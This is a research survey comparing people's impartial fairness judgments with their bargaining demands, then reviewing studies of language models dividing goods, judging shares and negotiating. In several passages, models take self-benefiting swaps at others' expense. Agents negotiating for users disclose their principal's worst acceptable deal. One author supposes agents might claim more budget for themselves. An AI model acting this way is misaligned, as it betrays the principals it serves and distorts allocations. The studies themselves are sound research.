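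These gaps are weaker evidence of negative markups than they appear. The buyer makes an offer at the same moment the seller states a minimum, so a higher minimum can't improve the offer and can only cause a rejection. The sellers were stating the least they would accept, whereas a demand in the Nash game is also what a person gets if the deal goes through.

### After a turn as arbitrator

The Finnish students played three rounds with new partners. Those who began as negotiators arbitrated in the second round and negotiated again in the third, on the same side as before. The others arbitrated, negotiated and arbitrated again. They learned their role at the start of each round and saw no results until the end. The instructions said that negotiators and arbitrators would change, so some students may have guessed that they would switch roles.

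Konow's model of self-deception implies that people should take less if they arbitrate first. Someone who has just ruled that €7 is fair should find it harder to believe that €7.50 is fair when their own money is at stake. Halko and Miettinen expected both the amounts people took when deciding alone and their bargaining demands to move closer to the arbitrators' average.

| Average for own side | Round 1, no arbitration yet | Round 2, after arbitrating | Round 3, after negotiating and arbitrating |
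|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, deciding alone | €7.43 | €8.26 | €8.14 |
| Rich, deciding alone | €6.87 | €6.77 | €6.79 |
| Poor, demand | €6.07 | €6.31 | €6.27 |
| Rich, demand | €5.40 | €4.72 | €4.81 |

When people decided alone, however, those who had arbitrated chose divisions further from the arbitrators' average than those who had not (*p* = 0.026). Halko and Miettinen conclude that arbitrating made people more self-serving.

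It would be safer to say that their choices became more spread out.

The working paper measures how far each person's division was, in either direction, from giving the poor negotiator €6.94. An even split is €0.94 away, and a division that equalises totals is €2.06 away. Anyone who switches from the first to the second therefore counts as moving away from the impartial view, although these were the arbitrators' two favourite divisions. This includes a rich negotiator who gives up €3 by switching.

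The averages for the rich barely changed, but the standard deviation of their choices rose from €2.29 to €3.10. Neither side's change was significant on its own. The amounts that the two sides assigned to the poor negotiator moved about €0.73 further apart on average, but the standard error was €0.78, so this could easily be chance.

The history of the result is another reason for caution. Halko and Miettinen looked at the data from their first 60 participants, saw the opposite of what they had predicted, and chose the final sample size to test for that opposite effect. Among those 60, the rich gave the poor less after arbitrating (€4.79 instead of €5.44), and the poor took slightly less for themselves. In the full sample, which includes those 60, the gap between what the rich gave the poor and what the poor took for themselves still widened, but this was because the poor took more, while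 the rich hardly changed what they gave.

The change in the rich negotiators' demands is clearer. Those who had arbitrated asked for €4.72 instead of €5.40 (*p* = 0.013), while the poor negotiators' demands did not change significantly. Before arbitrating, the rich asked for €0.34 more than the arbitrators awarded their side on average, and afterwards they asked for €0.34 less. They were no more generous when they decided alone, so they probably had not adopted a new fairness norm. They may have become more worried that negotiations would break down, or come to expect the poor to hold out for more.

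Negotiating first did not bias people when they later arbitrated. In the second round, arbitrators who had been poor awarded the poor negotiator €6.75, and those who had been rich awarded €7.11. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to self-interest. In Konow's study, by contrast, former stakeholders favoured the stranger in their old position.

Halko and Miettinen attribute this to the fact that only luck separated rich from poor, and note that Konow also found less bias when the differences were arbitrary. Konow's participants had worked for their money, which may have given them an excuse that the Finnish students lacked.

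Expectations may have influenced the arbitrators as well. Those who had earlier negotiated as the poor party awarded the poor almost one euro less for each extra euro they thought the rich demanded. They may have taken usual behaviour as a guide to what was fair, or assumed that negotiators shared their own view of fairness. First-round arbitrators showed no such pattern.

### Why arbitrating might matter

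The first of Halko and Miettinen's two explanations for the negotiators' behaviour is that arbitrating draws attention to the case for compensating the poorer side, and poor negotiators then act on it because it suits them. This would explain why the poor took more when they decided alone, but not why the rich did not respond in the same way. The proposed effect resembles that of moral reflection in the 2011 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues. *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, a laboratory experiment with a modified dictator game, suggests that moral reflection can also make people's views differ more, which would fit the wider spread among the rich.

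The second explanation is that the negotiators' decisions may have influenced each other, because they saw them all on one screen, together with the die that would determine which one counted. A rich negotiator might have lowered their demand to help the poor one, and then felt entitled to keep more when deciding alone. If so, the difference between the two choices does not measure only the fear of a breakdown.

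Some of the change could also come from practice, since people who negotiated in the second round had had longer to think about the game. All of them had arbitrated in the first round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of arbitrating. Adding a group that negotiated in both of the first two rounds would have made this possible.

The tests also compare different groups of people. Neither the working paper nor the version published in 2017 reports whether a person's own award as arbitrator predicts what that person later demands. If one arbitrator gave the poor €6 and another gave them €9, the two might later make the same demand as poor negotiators, or demands €3 apart, and we couldn't tell which from the averages. Other researchers could check, because every participant both arbitrated and negotiated, and the published article includes the data.

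Halko and Miettinen also calculate how much their results should lower a reader's confidence that arbitrating brings the two sides' choices closer together. Confidence of 90% should fall to about 49%, and confidence of 30% should fall to about 4%. The calculation assumes that the experiment had a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it existed, and it does not account for the possibility that practice hid the effect.

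### Later experiments

When the money is earned, deciding impartially first can have the effect that Halko and Miettinen originally expected. In *On the malleability of fairness ideals* (Dengler-Roscher, Montinari and colleagues, 2018), participants earned money in a task, then divided earnings both between two other people and between themselves and someone else. Those who made the impartial decision first were less selfish when their own money was at stake, but only if they had never taken part in similar experiments. The earned money could explain the contrast with the Finnish results, but the two experiments also differ in other ways, and the 2018 experiment involved no bargaining.

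In *When Norms are Abandoned*, Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) had the same people make an impartial choice and then bargain. They asked 114 students in Japan to choose one of three rules for dividing a shared pot, before a task determined who would contribute more to it. If bargaining failed, each person kept their own contribution. If the pot is 2,000 yen and the contributions are 400 and 100, equal division gives each person 1,000. Equal gain returns the contributions and splits the rest equally, giving 1,150 and 850. Proportional division gives 1,600 and 400.

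When two people who had chosen the same rule met, each could follow it or insist on bargaining. Individuals followed it 74% of the time, but either person could force bargaining, and 48% of pairs bargained. Among those who had chosen proportional division, 89.5% of people with the smallest contribution abandoned it, while nobody with either of the two largest contributions did. Among those who had chosen equal division, no low contributor abandoned it, but two thirds of those with the largest contribution did. The 74% figure therefore overstates how firmly people hold to an impartial choice, because many of them were following a rule that paid them well.

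Buchan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their ultimatum game. In some sessions the buyer kept 200 points if there was no deal. Americans thought this made a lower price fair, while Japanese students thought the stronger buyer should pay more. Fairness judgments correlated with behaviour among American buyers (0.47) and Japanese sellers (0.45), the two groups favoured by their own country's view of fairness. The correlations were not significant among Japanese buyers (−0.19) or American sellers (0.26). The difference between the two groups of buyers is unlikely to be chance, but with about 40 people in each group, the difference between the sellers could easily be.

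In Pham and colleagues' demand games, 46% of demands were closest to equal gain, the most common result whichever rule people had originally chosen. People may have come to see equal gain as fair, but it always lies between the other two rules, so a demand can be close to it for other reasons. In the example, a high contributor who believes in equal division and adds a markup of 150 yen demands 1,150. A high contributor who believes in proportional division but expects the other side to demand 850 also demands 1,150, which is a markup of −450.

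## How do language models judge a division with and without a share of their own?

Researchers have asked language models to divide goods among other people and, less often, to judge a division in which the model receives a share. Most of this work uses puzzles with a few items that several people value differently. A division of these items can be fair by one standard and unfair by another, so researchers can see which standard a model's answers follow.

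### Dividing goods among strangers

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had put to human respondents in 2007. Each model answered every problem 100 times. The prompt listed how much each person valued each item and asked for the fairest allocation. The models could leave items unallocated.

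One problem has three people and four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

If Person 1 gets item 4, Person 2 gets items 1 and 2, and Person 3 gets item 3, everyone ends up with 45. All three would do better if Person 1 got item 1, Person 2 got items 2 and 3, and Person 3 got item 4, which would give them 48, 60 and 52 respectively. This second division is also envy-free, meaning nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. Giving each item to whoever values it most produces the largest total, 165, but leaves Person 2 with 20 and Person 3 with 97.

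Human respondents most often chose the equal division (32.6%), even though another division would have made everyone better off. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. GPT-4o and Claude most often proposed the envy-free division with values of 48, 60 and 52, while Llama most often proposed the division with the largest total value.

The other problems followed the same pattern. People chose a division that minimised inequality in 30.7% of their answers, and the models did so in 6.5% to 8.5%. People maximised the total in 12.4% of answers, compared with 16.8% for Gemini and 36.2% for Llama. The models were closer to people in how often they chose envy-free divisions, and Claude chose them more often (51.1%) than people did (43.8%).

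Equal divisions can be hard to find. There are 81 ways to hand out all four items in the problem above, and finding the one that gives everyone 45 requires searching through the combinations. The models' explanations describe a simpler procedure of handing out items one at a time to people who value them highly. This often produces a large total or an envy-free division, but rarely an equal one.

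Hosseini and Khanna also had the models pick from four or five ready-made divisions, most of them popular human answers, so that the models didn't have to find a division themselves. GPT-4o and Claude now chose the equal division in the problem above more than 80% of the time. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose equality in any of the five problems tested this way. On another menu, where all five options were unequal, GPT-4o picked the least unequal one in 89 of 100 answers and Claude in 73. Gemini picked the most unequal one, which also had the largest total, in 93 answers and Llama in 73.

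So two reasonable ways of measuring GPT-4o's impartial norm give nearly opposite results. The menu is probably the better guide to how the model ranks divisions, because a failed search can't affect the answer. But the menu itself can influence the answer, as the extra response option did for Telle and Tjøtta's spectators. A model that bargains must also come up with its own demand, so the divisions it proposes unaided may predict its behaviour better than the ones it picks from a list.

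Difficulty doesn't fully explain the results, either. In a problem with three items and 5 units of money, one obvious assignment of the items gives the three people 45, 40 and 45, and the money then brings the second person up to 45. Among human respondents, 55.1% found this solution. GPT-4o gave it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never gave it.

### What the word "fair" does

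In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a much larger set of problems. They generated the values at random for two to ten people and up to five items per person, and told the models to allocate the items "fairly" without defining the word.

Each answer received two scores. The first is the total value of the division as a fraction of the largest possible total. The second measures envy by comparing a person's bundle with someone else's after one item is removed from the other bundle. Removing an item allows for some envy, since items can't be split. A score of 100% means that nobody envies anyone after the removal. A score of 35% means that, in the worst comparison, someone's bundle is worth 35% of what remains of the other one.

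| | Average score for total value | Average score for low envy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Largest product of values | 86% | 100% |

The last row shows a standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values, as the Nash solution does when the disagreement point is zero. It gives up a little of the total value and keeps envy low. When Cookson and colleagues made some people's values higher than others' across the board, the models instead kept the total high, and their scores for avoiding envy fell quickly. A party who exaggerated how much they wanted everything would probably do well if these models made the division.

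The results were similar whether the prompt described dividing objects among people, heirlooms among siblings or machines among corporate teams. The models were better at avoiding envy in real problems from Spliddit, a website people have used to divide goods, than in the random ones.

Cookson and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward low envy. In one prompt, they defined the envy standard mathematically and presented it as a fairness criterion. Scores improved, but they still fell as people's values became more unequal. In another, they posed the same task as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or allocating goods. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores then stayed steady, while Claude continued to favour the total. They conclude that a mathematical objective works best because the word "fair" lets a model mix the stated criterion with its prior notion of fairness.

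The researchers also told the models to return only the allocation, without any reasoning. This favours rules that are easy to apply in one pass, such as giving each item to the highest bidder. But the mathematical prompt also banned reasoning, and GPT-4o and Gemini did better on that prompt, so a failure of calculation does not fully explain their high totals under the "fair" prompt.

Hosseini and Khanna found that asking for fairness has some effect. When they asked for the "most desirable" allocation, or just for "an allocation", all four models chose the one with the largest total more often. Maximising the total seems to have been these models' default, and the word "fair" only partly shifted them away from it.

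All of these models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer models would presumably have less trouble finding an equal division, but they would not necessarily choose it more often. Cookson and colleagues suspect that tendencies common to all three models come from the training text they largely share. If so, greater ability alone might not remove them.

The norm that models favour also depends on the task. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 one player dividing 30 points with another. The model could give up some of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Human observers punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. Equality is an easy standard to apply when both sides value the points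 equally.

### Giving the model a share

In two of their problems, Hosseini and Khanna also had the models divide the items in the role of one of the recipients. The table shows how much that recipient received in each model's most common answer, first when the model was an outsider and then when it had the recipient's role.

| | Problem above, Person 2 | Problem above, Person 3 | Second problem, Person 2 | Second problem, Person 3 |
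|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 → 20 | 52 → 54 | 48 → 48 | 43 → 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 → 40 | 52 → 54 | 48 → 48 | 43 → 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 → 40 | 52 → 97 | 93 → 48 | 20 → 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 20 → 20 | 97 → 97 | 93 → 93 | 20 → 20 |

The model's own role really gained in three of the 16 comparisons and lost in four. The two changes from 52 to 54 don't count as gains, because the researchers slightly altered the values in the version with a role and the person received the same item in both versions. Llama's most common payoff for itself never changed.

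Gemini's move from 52 to 97 is the clearest self-serving answer. As Person 3, it took an item it had given to Person 2 when it was an outsider, leaving Person 2 with 20 instead of 40. GPT-4o gained 9 in the second problem, while another person lost only 3.

Hosseini and Khanna read some of the losses as self-sacrifice, but the individual divisions suggest a different explanation. In three of the four cases, the model left an item undistributed, so nobody else gained anything. For example, Claude, as Person 2, left over an item worth 20 to itself and almost nothing to the others. Hosseini and Khanna note elsewhere that Claude tends to give each person one highly valued item and discard the rest, which may explain its loss here. In the fourth case, GPT-4o gave away an item worth 40 to itself and 43 to the recipient, which could reflect generosity or the usual preference for a large total.

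The role may not have caused all of the changes. In the problem above, the version that assigned a role also listed the people and items in a different order. When Hosseini and Khanna shuffled both without assigning a role, Claude's and Llama's most common answers changed. Addressing the model as "you" could also matter, because *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) finds that models are less likely to call a sentence fair when it is in the second person. GPT-4o's most common answer also accounted for only 20% to 43% of its responses.

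The human answers to the two versions of the problem above did not differ significantly. But those respondents answered a questionnaire about imaginary goods, so their share was not much more real than the models'.

### Four pirates and ten items

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put models in the role of recipient throughout. It built on an earlier experiment in which 150 people each imagined being one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure, then judged ten divisions. For each model, Han and colleagues created 150 simulated participants, each matched to one person from that experiment and given the same ten questions in the same order. The main comparison covers seven models, including the small Phi-4-14B and the most recent, GPT-5.6-Terra.

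In one question, the whole treasure is worth $241 to the participant, who receives a jacket and a rum barrel together worth $58. The other three pirates' bundles are worth $17, $73 and $93 to the participant. A proportional share is an equal fraction of what the whole treasure is worth to the person judging. Here that is a quarter of $241, or $60.25, so the participant's bundle falls just short. The division isn't envy-free either, since the participant would prefer the bundles worth $73 and $93.

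Envy-freeness is a stronger standard than proportionality when all the items are handed out. If none of the four bundles is worth more to you than your own, yours must be worth at least the average of the four, which is the proportional share. The reverse doesn't hold, because a participant with $65 of the $241 has more than a proportional share but could still envy someone with $80.

Because items can't be split, an envy-free or proportional division may not exist, so theorists have proposed weaker guarantees. Under envy-freeness up to one item, any envy must disappear if one item is removed from the envied bundle. The participant's jacket and rum barrel, worth $58, meet this test because the $93 bundle would be worth only $53 without its $40 diamond. A bundle is proportional up to one item if adding a single item would raise it to a proportional share. A third guarantee, the maximin share,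 is the most a person could be sure of getting if they sorted the items into four piles and then had to take the worst one.

The experiment had five versions, which differed in what participants saw and what they had to decide.

| Version | Bundles shown | Whose values | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own only | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | All | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | All | Own | Keep it or swap with another pirate? |
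| 4 | All | Own and others' | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | All | Own and others' | Keep it or swap with another pirate? |

Han and colleagues counted a share as judged fair if the participant called it acceptable or declined to swap. The next table gives the percentage of shares judged fair for four of the models.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one item | Envy-free up to one item |
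|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 66.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100.0 | 47.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3 | 48.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97.1 | 64.0 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 81.7 | 58.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.2 |

People and models ranked the standards in the same order, but people accepted the three weaker guarantees almost half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. Of the seven models, only DeepSeek-70B answered at rates close to the human ones.

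More capable models did not match individual people better. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as its human counterpart 60.9% of the time, compared with 67.4% for Phi-4. Agreement was highest when the bundle was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with one another. Han and colleagues warn that a model with such strict standards could reject deals that the person it represents would accept.

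### Swapping and judging

In version 5, participants could see whether a swap would help or hurt the other pirate. When a swap would leave both pirates at least as well off, the models made it in 80% to 85% of cases and people in 47.5%. When participants could give another pirate a better bundle at their own expense, people did so in 17.1% of cases, Gemma 3 in 2.4%, and the other six models never did.

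The models differed more on swaps that benefited them and hurt the other pirate. When such a swap was available, people took it 71.7% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Phi-4 took it 99.5% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 only 34.8%. Most of these models were therefore more selfish than people, but this does not hold for models in general.

Three of the models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4, wrote out their reasoning before answering. Han and colleagues had another language model label the main criterion in each piece of reasoning. When the models were asked whether to swap in a division that was not envy-free, the main criterion was their own payoff in 65% to 97% of cases. When asked whether their share was acceptable, they more often applied a fairness standard. They compared their bundle with a proportional share in at least 75% of cases when they could see only that bundle,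 and mostly checked for envy when they could see all the bundles and everyone's values.

A second labelling model agreed with the first fairly well, but the labels don't always fit the behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 turned down about two thirds of the swaps that would have benefited it at another pirate's expense, even though, according to the labels, its reasoning about swaps concerned its own payoff. Han and colleagues treat the labels as a guide to general patterns rather than a reliable account of each answer.

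Asking whether a share is acceptable is close to asking what a stakeholder calls fair, and asking whether to swap it is closer to asking what they would demand, as both quantities were defined earlier. People called 73% of shares acceptable but kept only 31% when they could swap. Someone can think a share is good enough and still want a better one, much as A could call 62 tokens fair and ask for 70.

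The figures were 30% and 26% for GPT-5.6-Terra, and 28% and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models accepted hardly any shares that they would not also have kept. They may apply a strict fairness standard to both questions, but self-interest could also explain why they accepted nearly all envy-free shares and rejected nearly all the weaker ones. A participant who sees all the bundles is free of envy exactly when no swap would give them something they value more. A purely selfish participant would therefore keep an envy-free share and swap any other, just like someone who believed in envy-freeness as a principle.

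An outsider's judgment could show whether having a share of its own changes what a model considers acceptable. Suppose a model with nothing to gain sees the same four bundles and judges whether the pirate with the jacket and the rum barrel has an acceptable share. If it finds the share unacceptable, its rejection of the same share as a participant follows from its impartial norm; otherwise, being a participant has changed its judgment. Han and colleagues did not include this condition, but name judgments by impartial observers as a subject for future work.

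Comparing their results with those of Hosseini and Khanna doesn't show whether having a share makes models stricter. As outsiders, GPT-4o and Llama tolerated a good deal of inequality for the sake of a larger total. As recipients, newer models rejected shares that were only slightly below proportional. But the models, the items and the questions all differed. An outsider proposing a whole division also has to consider everyone's share, while a pirate has to consider only their own.

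### Does a model have any self-interest to remove?

Researchers designed impartial roles for people, who usually want money, but a language model doesn't spend the tokens it gives itself. If it has no interests at all, it is an impartial spectator in every role, and a veil of ignorance can't make it more impartial.

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes a hopeful version of this argument. Critics have long doubted that people can set aside who they are, as Rawls's veil requires. A language model has no inherited wealth, childhood or nationality to set aside, and loses nothing when taxes rise. It has also learned from the writing of people in many social positions. Neuman suggests that its judgments might therefore approach impartiality by combining many points of view, whereas Rawls tried to exclude them. He calls this a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas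 Nagel's "view from nowhere".

Neuman presents this as a hypothesis to test, with substantial caveats. Rich, literate and English-speaking people produce a disproportionate share of the text used to train models, and outsiders have often written the descriptions of marginalised groups. A model that sounds impartial may be reasoning in the way Rawls described, but it could also produce much the same words by averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the views of educated institutions, or giving the kind of answer that its developers rewarded. He proposes comparing models before and after the later stages of training, and using invented groups so that a model can't rely on training text about familiar ones such as rich and poor.

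He also expects the argument to weaken as models become agents with lasting memories, goals and roles in organisations. A chatbot giving advice about a budget has no stake in it, but an agent that needs part of that budget to complete its task may recommend more for itself, even if it has no experiences and no wish to survive.

Even a model without interests could favour one party, as Aguiar and colleagues' involved spectators favoured the stakeholder whose position matched their own. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed models in small societies with arbitrary group labels and had them share points. The agents favoured their own group after seeing its members favour one another. This favouritism almost disappeared when Chen scripted the earlier rounds so that the group treated everyone equally, and it reversed when the group had favoured the other side. This looks more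 like conformity than self-interest, but it would still distort a spectator's division if the prompt put the model in the same group as one of the parties.

Models show less sign of favouring other AI systems as a class. In *PowerBench* (2026), they were more likely to refuse a request when the user claimed to be an AI agent than when a human made the same request, particularly if granting it would shift power. This evidence is only indirect, because the models were responding to requests rather than dividing a surplus.

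For measurement, whether a model's choices respond to a payoff matters more than whether the model wants anything, and its choices sometimes respond strongly. GPT-5.6-Terra took almost every swap that benefited it at someone else's expense, although the treasure was imaginary and the prompt didn't tell it to maximise anything. In *Alignment Revisited*, a 2025 study of how models' stated principles differ from their choices, a change in the decision-maker's stake is one of the shifts that can trigger strategic reasoning.

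In other cases a payoff has much less influence. The observers in Liu and colleagues' punishment game had to give up between 0 and 9 of their 10 points to punish an unfair division. People punished less when they had to give up more points. The models generally responded less to the number of points required, and GPT-3.5 even punished more as it rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more like people, though still less strongly. A model may treat points in a prompt as something to maximise when the question is about a trade, and give them little weight when the question is about punishing someone.

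A one-sentence instruction can also change how much a model's own payoff affects its judgment. In another version of the treasure problem, Han and colleagues told some models that they were generous or selfish. Phi-4 had accepted every proportional share when it saw only its own bundle, but it accepted only 3% when told it was a selfish person who cared only about its own well-being. Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted every bundle worth more than half the total, but it accepted only 37% of them when told it was a generous person, apparently because it now judged its share too large. The effects were inconsistent across models and fairness standards. Still, the self-interest these models showed depended partly on the prompt, and a person's self-interest is much harder to change this way.

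### A payoff and a principal

Many models that negotiate will do so for someone else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes products that already dispute bills by phone or make sales on a user's behalf. The user is the agent's principal, the person whose interests it is supposed to serve. The principal benefits from a good deal, even though the agent still gains nothing.

In the token example, a researcher could tell a model "You are A, and each token is worth $1 to you", or could tell it that it is negotiating for Anna, who is in A's position. The numbers are the same, but only the second prompt describes a person who would lose money if the model gave too much away. It also gives the model a duty to Anna that may have little to do with fairness. A lawyer can privately think that a client deserves 50 tokens and still ask for 70, because that is part of the job. If a model does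 the same, the extra 20 tokens are markup, and there is no judgment shift. If the model comes to call 62 tokens fair for Anna after taking her side, its judgment has shifted by 12 tokens without any self-interest, as advocates' judgment may when they come to believe in their client's case.

Models also vary widely in how well they serve a principal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on negotiations over matters such as refunds and deposits. Individual models completed 6% to 75% of their negotiations successfully without breaching a duty to the principal. Of the agreements reached, 48% breached at least one such duty. In 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, the agent told the other side the worst deal its principal would accept, and in these tests one such sentence was enough to lose the principal's entire gain. If an agent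 bargaining for Anna gets only 40 tokens, it may have represented her badly, and the result would then be weak evidence of what it would call fair.

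## Do a language model's norms carry over to its own demands?

No published study appears to have asked a language model for a fair division from an impartial position and then had the same model bargain for a share. Han and colleagues note that earlier work on fairness had used models as third-party planners, and their own treasure experiment used them only as recipients. Hosseini and Khanna used both positions, but nobody else had to agree to the model's division, so the model had no reason to ask for more or less than it wanted. It is therefore unknown whether a model that gives C 50 tokens as a spectator would demand 50 or 70 in C's place. Gächter and Riedl found little sign that the judgments people give before learning their roles predict how they bargain, and models could be more or less consistent than people.

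*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested whether a model's judgment of a person affects how much money it gives them. Models judged a person who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who did, then allocated imaginary money to that person. Claude condemned the remark and gave the person less than it gave someone who had called the two equally likely. GPT-4o also condemned the remark, but its allocations didn't reflect that judgment. So a model's judgment can fail to affect its choices even when no bargaining is involved. However, the models were judging a person's remark, not how to divide a surplus.

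### Offers and lowest acceptable shares

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a Becker Friedman Institute working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both sides of the ultimatum game for stakes of $10 to $10,000. As proposer, a model either decided for itself or advised a user, and the responder was either a person or another AI. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share a responder should accept. They ran each version 50 times and gave the models no personality and no principle to follow.

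| Model | Average share offered | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer slightly more than 40% of the stake on average, and their most common offer is half. Only the larger Llama came close to that average, and it did so by combining very different offers. With $10 at stake and another AI as responder, it offered about 92% when it played for itself but advised a user to offer about 20%.

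The wording may explain some of this generosity. In the prompt, the model had $10 "to distribute between yourself and" another model, and on the answer form it had to enter an amount to "keep" and an amount to "distribute". A model could enter the full $10 under "distribute" without meaning to give it all away. Araujo and Uhlig read the models' explanations and concluded that the very generous offers were not errors. Still, most of these models are small, and all are well behind the best ones now in use.

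On average, each model offered more than the minimum it would accept as a responder, and models with higher minimums tended to make higher offers. Models therefore seem to adjust their offers to what the responder would accept, but this pattern doesn't hold in some settings. When DeepSeek advised a user who faced an AI, it recommended offering about $1 of $10. In that AI's position, DeepSeek would accept no less than about $2.70, so it would have refused the offer it recommended. When the responder was human, it recommended offering about half.

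To measure how well proposers adjusted, Araujo and Uhlig compared what a proposer could expect to earn with the most it could have earned. If the responder's threshold is *t* and the total is *U*, the most the proposer can keep is *U* − *t*, and any offer below *t* earns nothing. They used the model's own average threshold when the responder was an AI and assumed a threshold of 25% when it was a person. DeepSeek's advice for bargaining with an AI lost the user 100% of the attainable payoff, compared with about 31% for bargaining with a person. GPT-5 mini's advice for bargaining with an AI lost 96%, but its offers and thresholds in that setting both averaged around 1% of the money. Because the method counts an offer that misses by a fraction of a percentage point as a total loss, the 96% figure is weak evidence about how well GPT-5 mini understood the game.

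The model misjudged voters more clearly in Ali's voting game. As a voter, it rejected every plan that would cost its own group points, but as a proposer it kept offering such plans.

### A norm, or fear of rejection?

Suppose a proposer with $10 believes the responder is certain to accept $5, has an 80% chance of accepting $4, and has a 60% chance of accepting $3. The proposer would keep $5 by offering $5, an average of 0.8 × $6 = $4.80 by offering $4, and an average of 0.6 × $7 = $4.20 by offering $3. A proposer who cares only about money will therefore offer half, just like one who believes in equal shares. If the first proposer sincerely thinks that proposers deserve $8, its markup is −$3, and we cannot infer that belief from its offer.

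A proposer may also make an even offer because of the responder's norm rather than their own. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a social norm for the ultimatum game under which proposers should make fair offers and responders should reject unfair ones, even at their own expense. A proposer who expects others to enforce this norm will comply even if they don't hold it themselves. An even split can also be just a shortcut, as in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*.

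The explanations that Araujo and Uhlig collected suggest that the models' offers were a response to the risk of rejection. Models mentioned fairness most often as a way to get an offer accepted. Many abandoned equal splits when the stakes or the opponent changed, but still described their offers as fair. Mistral told one user that "A fair proposition could be keeping $1 for myself and distributing $9". Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations are not reliable evidence of how a model arrived at its offer.

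The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, because one player divides the money and the other has no say. According to *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), language model agents often show a strong preference for fairness in this game, so fear of rejection can't account for all even splits. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task, also had a significant effect on their choices. To estimate how much of an ultimatum offer comes from fear, a researcher would need to run both games on the same model with the same instructions. Even then, the dictator has a stake in the split, so its choice is not an impartial judgment of what is fair.

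### Norms that the researcher supplies

An elicited norm is the one a model applies when a researcher asks it for a division without saying which principle to use, while an assigned norm is one the researcher writes into the prompt. If a researcher tells A to believe in equal money and A demands 67 of the 100 tokens, the demand shows that A followed the instruction, but not what A would have given as the fair division without it.

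Assigning norms has the advantage that the researcher decides which agents get which norm, so a difference in their demands must come from the assignment. With an elicited norm, the model might have worked out its demand first and then adjusted its idea of fairness to match, a possibility that also complicates the results for people. But assigning a norm adds a new source of error to the gap between norm and demand. If A is told to believe in equal money and asks for 75 tokens, the extra 8 could be a judgment shift, a markup, a miscalculation of what equal money requires, or a failure to take the instruction seriously.

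In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a "belief" by telling it that it was greedy, fair or selfless. The prompt described a greedy person as selfish, a fair person as willing to share equally, and a selfless person as willing to give everything to others. Two agents had up to five rounds to divide $10. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer made another, and both got nothing if they never agreed. Six models played 2,700 games in all, with various instructions about how to reason.

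Agents also had to choose a label for each move from a list. Fair agents labelled their opening proposal as fair in 848 of 900 games, greedy agents chose a greedy label in 896 of 899, and selfless agents chose a generous one in 740 of 899. These labels are the agents' own descriptions, so Yadav and colleagues scored the amounts separately. They expected a greedy proposer to open by asking for at least $7, a fair one for exactly $5 and a selfless one for at most $3. They expected a greedy responder to accept a share of at least $6, a fair one exactly $5 and a selfless one at most $4. An agent's deviation score is its distance from the expected amount or from the nearest edge of the expected range, so a fair agent that asks for $9 scores 4. For rejected offers, a higher score counts as better because the agent turned down an offer far from its standard.

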